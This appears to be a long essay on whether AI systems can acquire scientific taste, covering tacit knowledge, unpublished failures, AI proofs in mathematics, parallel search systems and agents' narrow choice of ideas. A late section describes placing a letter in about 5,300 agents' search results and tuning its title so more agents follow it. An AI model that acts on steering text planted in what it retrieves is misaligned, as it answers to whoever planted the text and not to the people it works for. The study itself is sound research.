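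The Glasgow group learned some odd techniques, such as greasing a silk thread by drawing it behind the ear, and also learned when to believe a result. Before, they might have accepted a number after getting it several times in one morning. The Russian physicist would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. He did his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which roughly halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each run, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. The group learned how to choose runs and interpret their results by watching him.

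Collins thought that papers could convey some tacit knowledge. He suggested that scientists report how many months and runs a result had taken, so that others would know how long to persist. He thought some tacit knowledge stays unwritten only because researchers don't realise that others need it, or don't realise that it matters. A detailed enough record might capture both kinds. He also accepted that people may never be able to spell out some abilities, such as speaking a native language.

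### Failures that nobody publishes

Scientific papers also leave out much that researchers could easily have written down. In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud, in the sense that its orderly form misrepresents the thinking behind the work. Papers report the approach that succeeded but rarely the reasonable alternatives that failed, so a model trained only on papers has few examples of those failures.

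*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives an example from research on solid electrolytes, the materials that carry charge in some new batteries. Several groups have tested and dropped the same families of materials without ever publishing the negative results, so an AI system that knows the literature perfectly could still recommend those materials.

Failures are useful when someone collects them. The same paper describes work from 2016 in which a machine learning model, trained partly on unpublished failed attempts, was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. *How to make AI models more accurate* reports that a language model from chemists at IBM Research also predicted chemical reactions more accurately after tuning on a mix of successful and unsuccessful experiments.

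Scientists have had little reason to publish negative results. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* ran for fifteen years and published only about 200 papers, according to Air Street Press. Its first paper examined 234 negative studies in leading medical journals and found that only 30% discussed statistical power, the chance that a study would detect a real effect. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. A model trained only on the fact that a study failed may learn to avoid good ideas that were badly tested.

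Papers omit details of successful work too. Liu and colleagues checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

### Recording the research as it happens

In computational research, much of this missing record now exists. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher's sessions with a coding agent already contain the instructions, failed runs and abandoned approaches as text. Their system turns these sessions into a structured history that keeps the failed attempts and the lesson from each. *XScientist* (2026) similarly keeps the discarded and repaired branches of experiments run by AI agents, along with the final result.

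Laboratory science is harder to record because less of it happens on a computer. *Notes2Skills* (2026) turns scientists' notebooks into instructions for AI agents and tries to preserve how sure the scientist was of each observation. It does not claim to recover expertise that nobody recorded. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), experienced scientists said they had trouble passing on what they knew. One of the 12 participants wanted AI to notice a mistake at the bench and warn whoever used the protocol next.

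*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) is more optimistic about recovering the decisions a paper leaves unwritten. It sorts them by whether they can be recovered from the code of related papers, the results of running the paper's own code, or the habits common to many implementations. This scheme is practical for reproducing software. But the paper defines tacit knowledge as what becomes recoverable with enough resources, which excludes anything that people like Polanyi thought was beyond recovery.

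Gong, Gu and colleagues went further and trained on the traces. Of the 13,271 decisions in their data, the researchers later abandoned 11.5% and replaced another 12.1%. In one experiment, a language model predicted the next decision in a project from the first one, two or three. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the researchers had done. The table gives average scores across the three lengths of history, with different kinds of advice that another model wrote from earlier projects.

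| Advice given to the model | Average similarity (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Drawn from final papers | 1.33 |
| Drawn from decision histories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Drawn from decision histories in the real order | 1.62 |

Advice from the final papers added nothing on average, as one would expect from Medawar's complaint. Most of the useful information seems to be in the order of decisions. Gong, Gu and colleagues also trained a small model directly on the histories, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51.

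These scores measure resemblance to human researchers, so a model that copies a poor decision gets full marks. The data also has survivorship bias. Every project in it led to a paper, so the 11.5% are abandoned parts of projects that succeeded, and projects that researchers gave up entirely are missing. Only about 4% of the roughly 15,000 papers initially considered had a usable history.

Liu and colleagues found that agents made faster progress on open-ended research tasks when given records of earlier failures, but the records could also keep a capable agent from exploring beyond what earlier runs had tried. An approach that failed for a weak agent, or with too little compute, may deserve another attempt.

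Better records could fix some of these faults. Air Street Press proposes that scientists write down the options they considered, with the expected result and cost of each, before they know the outcome. It also suggests that laboratories sometimes pay to run their second choice. That would show what some of the rejected options would have produced, although it could double the cost of a large project. To test whether such records teach taste, the essay proposes training one model on papers alone and another on papers and decision histories, then having both rank experiments for laboratories that neither has seen. If the histories help only in the laboratory that produced them, the model has learned local habits.

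### Why taste goes out of date

Even a complete record describes only finished research. As discoveries lead researchers to new problems, the intuitions they formed on earlier ones become less reliable. On this argument, only new experiments can keep taste up to date.

Suppose, for illustration, that a research group gains 20 units of taste a year from its experiments, and that 20% of its existing taste becomes obsolete each year as the frontier moves. Its taste settles at 100 units, where it gains and loses 20 units a year. If the frontier starts moving twice as fast and 40% becomes obsolete each year, the same experiments support only 50 units. To get back to 100, the group has to run twice as many experiments or learn twice as much from each.

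Training on every textbook, paper and expert interview would give an AI system a large but one-time gain in knowledge. How long that gain lasts depends on how well old lessons carry over to new problems. The social science model did worse on recent management articles after training on older ones, which suggests that standards can shift noticeably in a few years. Other knowledge may last longer. For example, Sol and Opus 5 correctly predicted the effects of a code change in runs they had never seen, presumably because the principles behind it were familiar.

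Faster AI research would put more pressure on this stock of experience. If AI systems find better methods without a matching increase in experiments, the frontier will move faster, but new experience will accumulate at the same rate. Small experiments could make up some of the difference if their lessons still hold in larger ones.

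## The view that AI can extend a paradigm but not found one

Some discoveries change the standards a field uses to judge research. Many sceptics accept that an AI system can learn a field's present standards from citations, journal decisions or outcomes, but doubt that it could replace those standards with better ones.

### Kuhn and Boden

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described such changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, most research is normal science, in which researchers accept a paradigm and solve the puzzles it supplies, such as applying a known theory to a new case. The paradigm also determines what counts as a good puzzle and an acceptable solution. Researchers usually set aside results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. If serious anomalies build up, the field may lose confidence in the paradigm and move to a rival with different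 problems and standards. The evidence available at the time can't always settle which paradigm is better. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted planetary positions no better than the earth-centred system it eventually replaced.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied creativity in people and computers, distinguished three ways of producing new ideas in *The Creative Mind* and later work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can think of things the old rules excluded. One of her examples is the chemist August Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring, made when chemists thought of carbon molecules as open strings. Finding another open string would have been exploratory, but the ring was transformational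 because he had to drop the assumption that a string has two ends.

### Why a new paradigm may look like bad research

The sceptics' argument rests on how a system learns what is valuable. Scientific Judge, a model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations, learned to predict which papers other researchers would soon take up. The first paper of a new paradigm may score badly on this measure, because it drops problems the field cares about and becomes useful only after others have adopted its terms. A system trained to score well would learn to avoid writing such papers.

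Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts an example from physics around 1900. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth moves through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Lorentz's mature theory and Einstein's gave the same predictions for the experiments of the time, so a judge in 1905 who cared only about fit with the data would have had no reason to prefer either, and one who also valued continuity with existing physics would have picked Lorentz's.

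Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that AI faces an earlier obstacle, which is coming up with the idea at all. He draws on a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are getting good at deduction, but have no mechanism for the jump. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data in which to find a pattern.

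The usual reply is that people who founded paradigms also built on existing ideas. Einstein took the principle of relativity from mechanics and the constant speed of light from electromagnetism, and general relativity uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. Kuhn thought revolutions grow out of normal science, since only people who know precisely what to expect will notice an anomaly. An AI system that is very good at normal science should therefore notice many anomalies. Most of them will be measurement errors or minor puzzles, though, and it is disputed whether AI has the judgment to pick out the one that should overturn a theory.

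### The unit distance problem

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so we can now examine where the new ideas came from. Mathematics is an easier test than physics in one respect, because a proof can be valid however odd it looks, so an idea that goes against current taste can still succeed.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that for any fixed δ > 0, no arrangement could reach *n*^(1+δ) pairs when *n* is large. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements. OpenAI (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that it had been testing the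 model on a collection of Erdős's problems. People therefore both posed the question and chose to give it to the model.

Each point of Erdős's grid can be written as a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from richer number systems studied in algebraic number theory. It also let the degree of the system, a measure of its complexity, grow with the number of points. Number theorists already had the theorems needed to show that suitable systems exist.

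Nine mathematicians discuss the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Noga Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Will Sawin, explains why people had missed the idea. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's numbers with one richer number system and keep it fixed. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever system you choose, so there is no sign that the choice matters. The bound improves only when the system's degree keeps growing. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of increasing the degree, but he found this "very scary" because such constructions are hard to reason about and often fail.

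Human taste was a handicap here because most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that a large majority of it was spent looking for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks suitable experts would have found one with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. The model may have had better judgment about where to look, or it may have had less to lose than a mathematician by looking somewhere unlikely.

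Gowers proposes a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert would need *k* bits of hints to reconstruct it, and would then take time *t* to finish. Without the hints, the expert could try every possible sequence of them, so the difficulty is something like

2^*k* + *t*

A proof that needs 10 bits of hints takes about a thousand guesses, and one that needs 30 takes about a billion. Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance proof would be few and mostly general. Two are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the known construction, and Sawin supplied a more specific one about growing the degree. Gowers guesses that a related proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which brought unexpected tools into geometry, would have needed many more bits, though he says he is speculating wildly.

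By this measure, the unit distance proof is an impressive case of combinational creativity. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, similarly said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented something fundamentally new.

The proof still led to further work. That same month, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used number systems of growing degree to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures for real numbers. It concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a set. The set 1 to 10 has 19 sums and 42 products, while the first ten powers of two have 55 sums and 19 products. Erdős conjectured that for large sets at least one of these counts must be close to the square of the set's size. Bloom and colleagues built sets of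 real numbers for which both counts fall clearly short of that, although the conjecture may still hold for whole numbers. They write that OpenAI's counterexample prompted them to try. They discussed early ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro and took one short lemma from it, but the main ideas were their own.

People also improved the original result. The simple explicit version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* exceeds Erdős's exponent of 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the gain to 0.014. By June, papers on related questions, such as *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), were citing the disproof.

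### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, a map that is reversible near every point, meaning that nearby inputs always give different outputs, must be reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't reveal which input produced it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, they report that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to the map.

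Blind search is an unlikely explanation for the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) notes that about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel for it to work, far more than anyone is free to choose. He then shows that much of this apparent coincidence comes from school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, so there are three ways to write one as linear times quadratic, and the multiplication can't be reversed. But if the two polynomials have no root in common, a slightly changed cubic has only one factorisation close to the original, so the multiplication can be reversed near that factorisation.

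The last step restricts this multiplication to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for one kind of slice, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why. He and others worked out this account after the model had produced the counterexample, so it shows that the counterexample uses existing ideas but not how the model arrived at it. The counterexample settled the question for three or more variables, but not for two.

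### The Unique Games Conjecture

In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026), Schneier sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is harder to put in either category.

Subhash Khot posed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns large sets of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after some value *p*. Khot conjectured that when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

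Proofs of this kind rely on a code, a way of writing out information at great length so that a checker who reads only a few entries will probably catch an error. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof since about 2009. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither of the two she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

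A few weeks later, after working through the proof with Khot and other experts, she described the code in more familiar terms. The abstract of her November talk, which Aaronson (2026) posted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, calls the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in the field, but earlier attempts based on it got stuck on an obstacle that the new code's tree structure avoids. So the method looks like a real invention that specialists can connect to what they already knew.

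People were inventing codes for related problems at the same time. Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, with a new code they had invented, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), a Chinese article about the episode. They rushed out a 95-page draft on 14 September, three days after Minzer heard the rumour of OpenAI's proof. Their work suggests that the field was already looking for an advance like a new code. In Kuhn's terms, the AI proof is normal science of a very high order, because it answers the field's question by the field's own standards.

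Moshkovitz's first reaction also bears on the sceptics' argument, because a judge model that had learned from human preferences might well have marked down a paper that struck an expert as the work of someone on psychedelics. The proof survived because it came with a computer-checkable version. A strange new theory in physics or biology would have no such protection until somebody ran the experiments.

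### Solving, inventing and posing

AI systems can solve problems that people have posed, including some of the hardest. The evidence that they can invent methods is newer. In August 2026, Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he would be convinced by a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, in which an unfamiliar method beat all earlier bounds and led to a flurry of new work. He also wanted the method to look natural in hindsight. The Unique Games proof was surprising, and experts are studying it, but it is still uncertain whether its code will come to seem natural or solve other problems. The evidence also varies across fields. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the submissions to their test of machine learning research.

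None of these results shows whether an AI system can pose a problem that reorganises a field, because all the problems were already famous. Posing a problem can matter more than solving it. Khot's conjecture shaped the study of approximation for 24 years before anyone proved it. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials that bears on the limits of quantum computers, and according to Aaronson some graduate students built their whole research programmes around it. In the autumn of 2026 an internal Claude model helped a start-up prove that conjecture too.

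This lack of evidence partly reflects how companies test their models. Daniel Litt notes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through lists of problems, whereas a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Giving a model a list doesn't test whether it could have written a good one. Litt adds that many people in his area, algebraic geometry, work on long programmes that need new theory, and that AI had barely affected this work by May. Computer programs have proposed their own concepts and conjectures since the 1970s, but it is much harder to propose a conjecture that a field will want to spend decades on.

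If AI systems remain much better at solving problems than at posing them, good problems could become scarce. Tao says that people are now mining the stock of fruitful open problems in a non-renewable way (quoted in Willison 2026). He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour can set off a rush of AI-powered work. Gowers expects the imbalance to be temporary, and guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions. Other researchers took about two years to show how much followed from Khot's conjecture, so confirming that AI has become good at this could take a while.

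### Models that know only the past

Tests can avoid the wait by using discoveries whose value is already clear. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test of whether a system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

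Michael Hla has built a small model in this spirit. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics. Failure by a model of this size would be weak evidence about larger ones. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, which would be 66 billion for Hla's model. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion, about 900 times what he used and possibly more than survives from the period. Developers could make up some of the difference by using mathematics problems that need no modern knowledge to train the model to reason.

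A success would also need careful checking, because modern prefaces and footnotes in reprinted books can reveal later discoveries, and so can the prompts. For example, an experimenter who asks the model how gravity might bend space has already supplied the most important idea.

The 1911 cutoff in Hassabis's test makes problem selection easier. Einstein had realised by 1907 that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to that year would have the problem, and the first steps towards its solution, in its training data. With a 1906 cutoff, the training data would include special relativity, but the model would have to identify gravity as the next problem on its own.

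## The view that enough parallel search makes taste unnecessary

AI systems may be able to try so many ideas that they don't need to tell in advance which are good. This works if each attempt takes few resources and a success is easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A researcher with better taste, whose attempts succeed 5% of the time, needs only about 60 attempts for the same chance. The 240 attempts she avoids matter a lot if each takes a month, but very little if each takes a second.

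Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests, based on one experiment, that the "sheer volume of ideas" might make up for a lack of taste. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

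Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that if taste only means picking directions that lead to good results, research may need diversity more than taste. They point out that an elegant-sounding statistical method may do worse than simply training a model on its own answers.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, which could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the researchers could not. The winning method was also the best of about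 150, so its score is partly luck. Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. Both sets of runs did about equally well, so the experts' choice of direction added no measurable benefit.

But all of these agents used some judgment in their search. Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when they could set their own workflow, because they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment. They did much worse when they had to work through a long list of prewritten, specific ideas. Wen and colleagues also argue that a search guided only by scores may abandon a good idea because one setting made the training unstable, whereas an agent that reads the logs can fix the setting and try again. Such judgment is experimental taste, and the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed compared with the number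 of ideas the agents tried.

### How much extra attempts improve the best result

The gain from extra attempts depends on how the value of ideas varies. A common model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* is

P(value > *x*) = *x*^(−*a*)

where the least valuable idea is worth 1. The number *a* is called the tail index, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The best of *N* ideas is usually worth about as much as the level that only one idea in *N* exceeds. Setting *x*^(−*a*) equal to 1/*N* gives

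best of *N* ≈ *N*^(1/*a*)

With 100 times as many attempts, the best result is therefore 10 times as good if *a* is 2, and about 4.6 times as good if *a* is 3. By the same formula, a researcher whose taste makes all their ideas twice as valuable does as well as a colleague with four times as many attempts if *a* is 2, or eight times as many if *a* is 3.

This assumes that somebody can tell which result is best. Suppose instead that a judge scores the ideas imperfectly, that values follow a bell curve, and that the scores have a correlation of *r* with the true values (1 would be a perfect judge and 0 a useless one). An idea that scores 2 standard deviations above average is then, on average, only 2*r* standard deviations better than average. So the expected gain from taking the top-scoring idea is

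*r* × (expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve)

The table gives this gain in standard deviations.

| Ideas to choose from | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.85 |

A judge with *r* = 0.5 who chooses among 10 ideas does about as well as one with *r* = 0.3 who chooses among 100. Extra ideas become a worse substitute for good judgment as the numbers grow. If the better judge chooses among 100 ideas, the poorer judge needs about 40,000 to do as well, and the top-ranked idea will often be one the judge overrated.

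### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Mathematical search can avoid errors of judgment by using a computer program to evaluate candidate solutions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes such a system, FunSearch. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three in a line. Each coordinate in the grid is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The aim is to find the largest possible cap set. In two dimensions, the grid has 9 points and the largest cap set has 4. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, which is far too many to check every possible set.

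A person writes a program that builds a set by adding points in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a line. The language model writes only the priority function, which gives each point a number. FunSearch runs the function, checks the resulting set and records its size as the score. It discards functions that crash or give invalid sets. It then puts some of the best functions so far into a new prompt, asks the model to combine or improve them, and repeats. This search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

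*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classes FunSearch as enumerative search because it generates candidates and tests each one. But FunSearch still depended on good suggestions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used related objects called admissible sets to make large cap sets in higher dimensions. They could not find the same admissible sets with a general-purpose solver, with random changes to programs, or with a different language model. Human judgment also helped. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers read the winning programs, noticed symmetries in the solutions, and restricted the search to sets with those symmetries.

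AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor, can change much larger pieces of code. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator to score programs. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database, and language models propose changes to them. The evaluator then runs and scores the new versions, and the best are added to the database. If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest scorers, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can instead keep several separate populations, called islands, or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

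*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Other developers soon built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another and compares it with those two on equal budgets. The paper also compares it with published results from ThetaEvolve, which adds reinforcement learning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists successors from 2026, including EvoX, which evolves the search method itself, and KernelFoundry, which looks for faster programs for graphics processors.

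*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system based on OpenEvolve to study how many ones fit in a table of zeros and ones without forming a smaller block of a given size that is all ones. The rows and columns of a block need not be adjacent. For example, a 3-by-3 table can hold at most 6 ones without forming a 2-by-2 block of ones. Larger tables are much harder to fill well, but a computer can check any proposed table almost at once, which makes the problem ideal for search.

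### Expensive tests and steps that depend on each other

Chen and colleagues could test 150 methods because each test trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, for a total of about 75 processor-hours. If each test needed a thousand processors for a week, the same search would take about 25 million processor-hours. A laboratory without that much computing power has to screen ideas in small experiments, which then serve as the imperfect judge.

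Wen and colleagues' results show how much such a judge can miss. The agents' best method for predicting which chat answers people prefer also scored 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on code. The second method tested this way scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, and they tested only that one.

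Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project requires ten decisions with ten options each, and only one sequence of choices works. If researchers can test each decision before making the next, ten machines can finish the project in ten rounds. Finishing in five rounds takes 100 machines, because each round must test every combination of options for two decisions, and finishing in one round takes ten billion. Epoch AI, a research group, points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that however many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes.

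Taste helps most in such a project when nobody can test the early decisions separately, because the team then has ten billion sequences to try. Someone who can correctly rule out half the options at each step cuts that to fewer than ten million.

Searching for software bugs is easier to divide among agents, since an agent that misses one bug doesn't spoil another agent's work. Even there, Anthropic expects coordination to work better than brute force. In its experiment, independent agents searched the areas assigned to them, while agents in a coordinated group could move to wherever bugs seemed easiest to find. The coordinated agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents relied on one another's work.

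### Agents that choose the same ideas

In the formulas above, *N* counts different ideas. If a thousand agents all pick from the same 50 projects, *N* is at most 50.

Wen and colleagues saw this happen when they gave nine agents no starting directions. They sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if every agent works on the same family and 3.17 bits if each works on a different one. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few families and ended with a score almost three times the human baseline. When each agent started from a different hint, even a vague one, the team improved faster and reached a higher final score.

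Ideas from many AI systems show the same narrowness. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and five agent designs. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed much closer to the literature the agents started from. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week trial in which agents run by 35 laboratories checked results well when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. People who use AI may be narrowing their work too. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, cites an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank.

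It isn't clear how much this narrowness hurts performance on a single task. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* found that agents with more varied ideas did better on a set of machine learning competitions. Chen and colleagues found no such link. When their agents tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, and the scores kept rising. If the popular method is good, refining it may raise scores more than looking elsewhere. On two other problems, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it started to score higher.

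Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more computing didn't close the gap. His method copies the agent's files into several parallel runs, each with an empty conversation history, and after a fixed time continues from the run with the highest score. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this scored 44.4% better than taking the best of several independent runs with the same total computing. The agents' own earlier reasoning seems to have partly held them back, and extra attempts of the same kind would not fix that.

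### Choosing projects by weighted lottery

Agents have more room to spread out when they choose whole projects, but they may not use it. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports a study by Fantl's group, Averroes Labs, in which 120 agents each picked an AI safety project. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. Human researchers spread out far more. The agents probably clustered because copies of a model tend to favour the same project.

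Averroes Labs' solution is a weighted lottery. An agent divides its field into five to ten areas and lists two or three example projects in each. It weights each area by how much promising work it contains, then draws one with a random number generator. It divides that area the same way, repeating the process until it has a single question that a first experiment could test. If 120 agents give three areas weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, about 48 agents will draw the first, 42 the second and 30 the third. Without the draw, all 120 might choose the first.

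The lottery spread the agents' choices as widely as if they had split over about 890 projects. Listing the options and then picking a favourite made no clear difference, so the spread came from the draw itself. The agents don't need to communicate, and Fantl advises them against lowering an area's weight for looking crowded, since the draw already deals with crowding.

A rough calculation shows what the lottery might be worth. If 120 agents choose at random from 60 equally likely projects, they cover about 52 different ones. With 890 projects, they cover about 112. If project values have a tail index of 2, the best of 112 is worth about 1.5 times the best of 52. But the lottery sometimes sends agents to projects they consider less promising, and if this made the average project about a third less valuable, the gain would disappear. Averroes Labs could not measure this loss. Some duplication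 is also useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

The lottery also works only if agents use it. Averroes Labs wrote a letter explaining the method and put a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents looking for a research direction. Giving the letter a title that matched the agents' searches raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the lottery from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Agents tended to ignore the letter if it gave orders, and many that searched for general advice on choosing a research direction preferred classics such as Hamming's talk. In 221 attempts, OpenAI's agents never opened the letter during a literature review.

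### Who decides what counts as success

Search can replace experimental taste when attempts take few resources, the agents' ideas really differ, and a quick test reliably picks out the best. The cap set problem meets these conditions because a larger valid set is better by definition. In most research, somebody has to design the test, which takes much of the judgment that once went into choosing ideas. Wen and colleagues expect designing these tests to become the main bottleneck in AI safety research.

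Designing a score can be slow even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the system often didn't reach a good solution when given a natural request, such as to improve the bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 24 dimensions. The experts spent many months finding problem statements, constraints and rewards that worked.

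Chen and colleagues had to decide how to measure whether a model had become less deceptive. They used three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. Agents that worked towards a single benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. Even with the same agents and many attempts, the result depended on how well people had chosen the score.

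Problem selection is harder to hand over to search. People chose cap sets, weak-to-strong supervision and the ten kinds of bad behaviour before any agent started work. To search for problems in the same way, a system would need a score for how much each one is worth solving. One candidate is novelty, which a program can measure without waiting years to see how the field judges the result.

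## Programs that search for what is new and interesting

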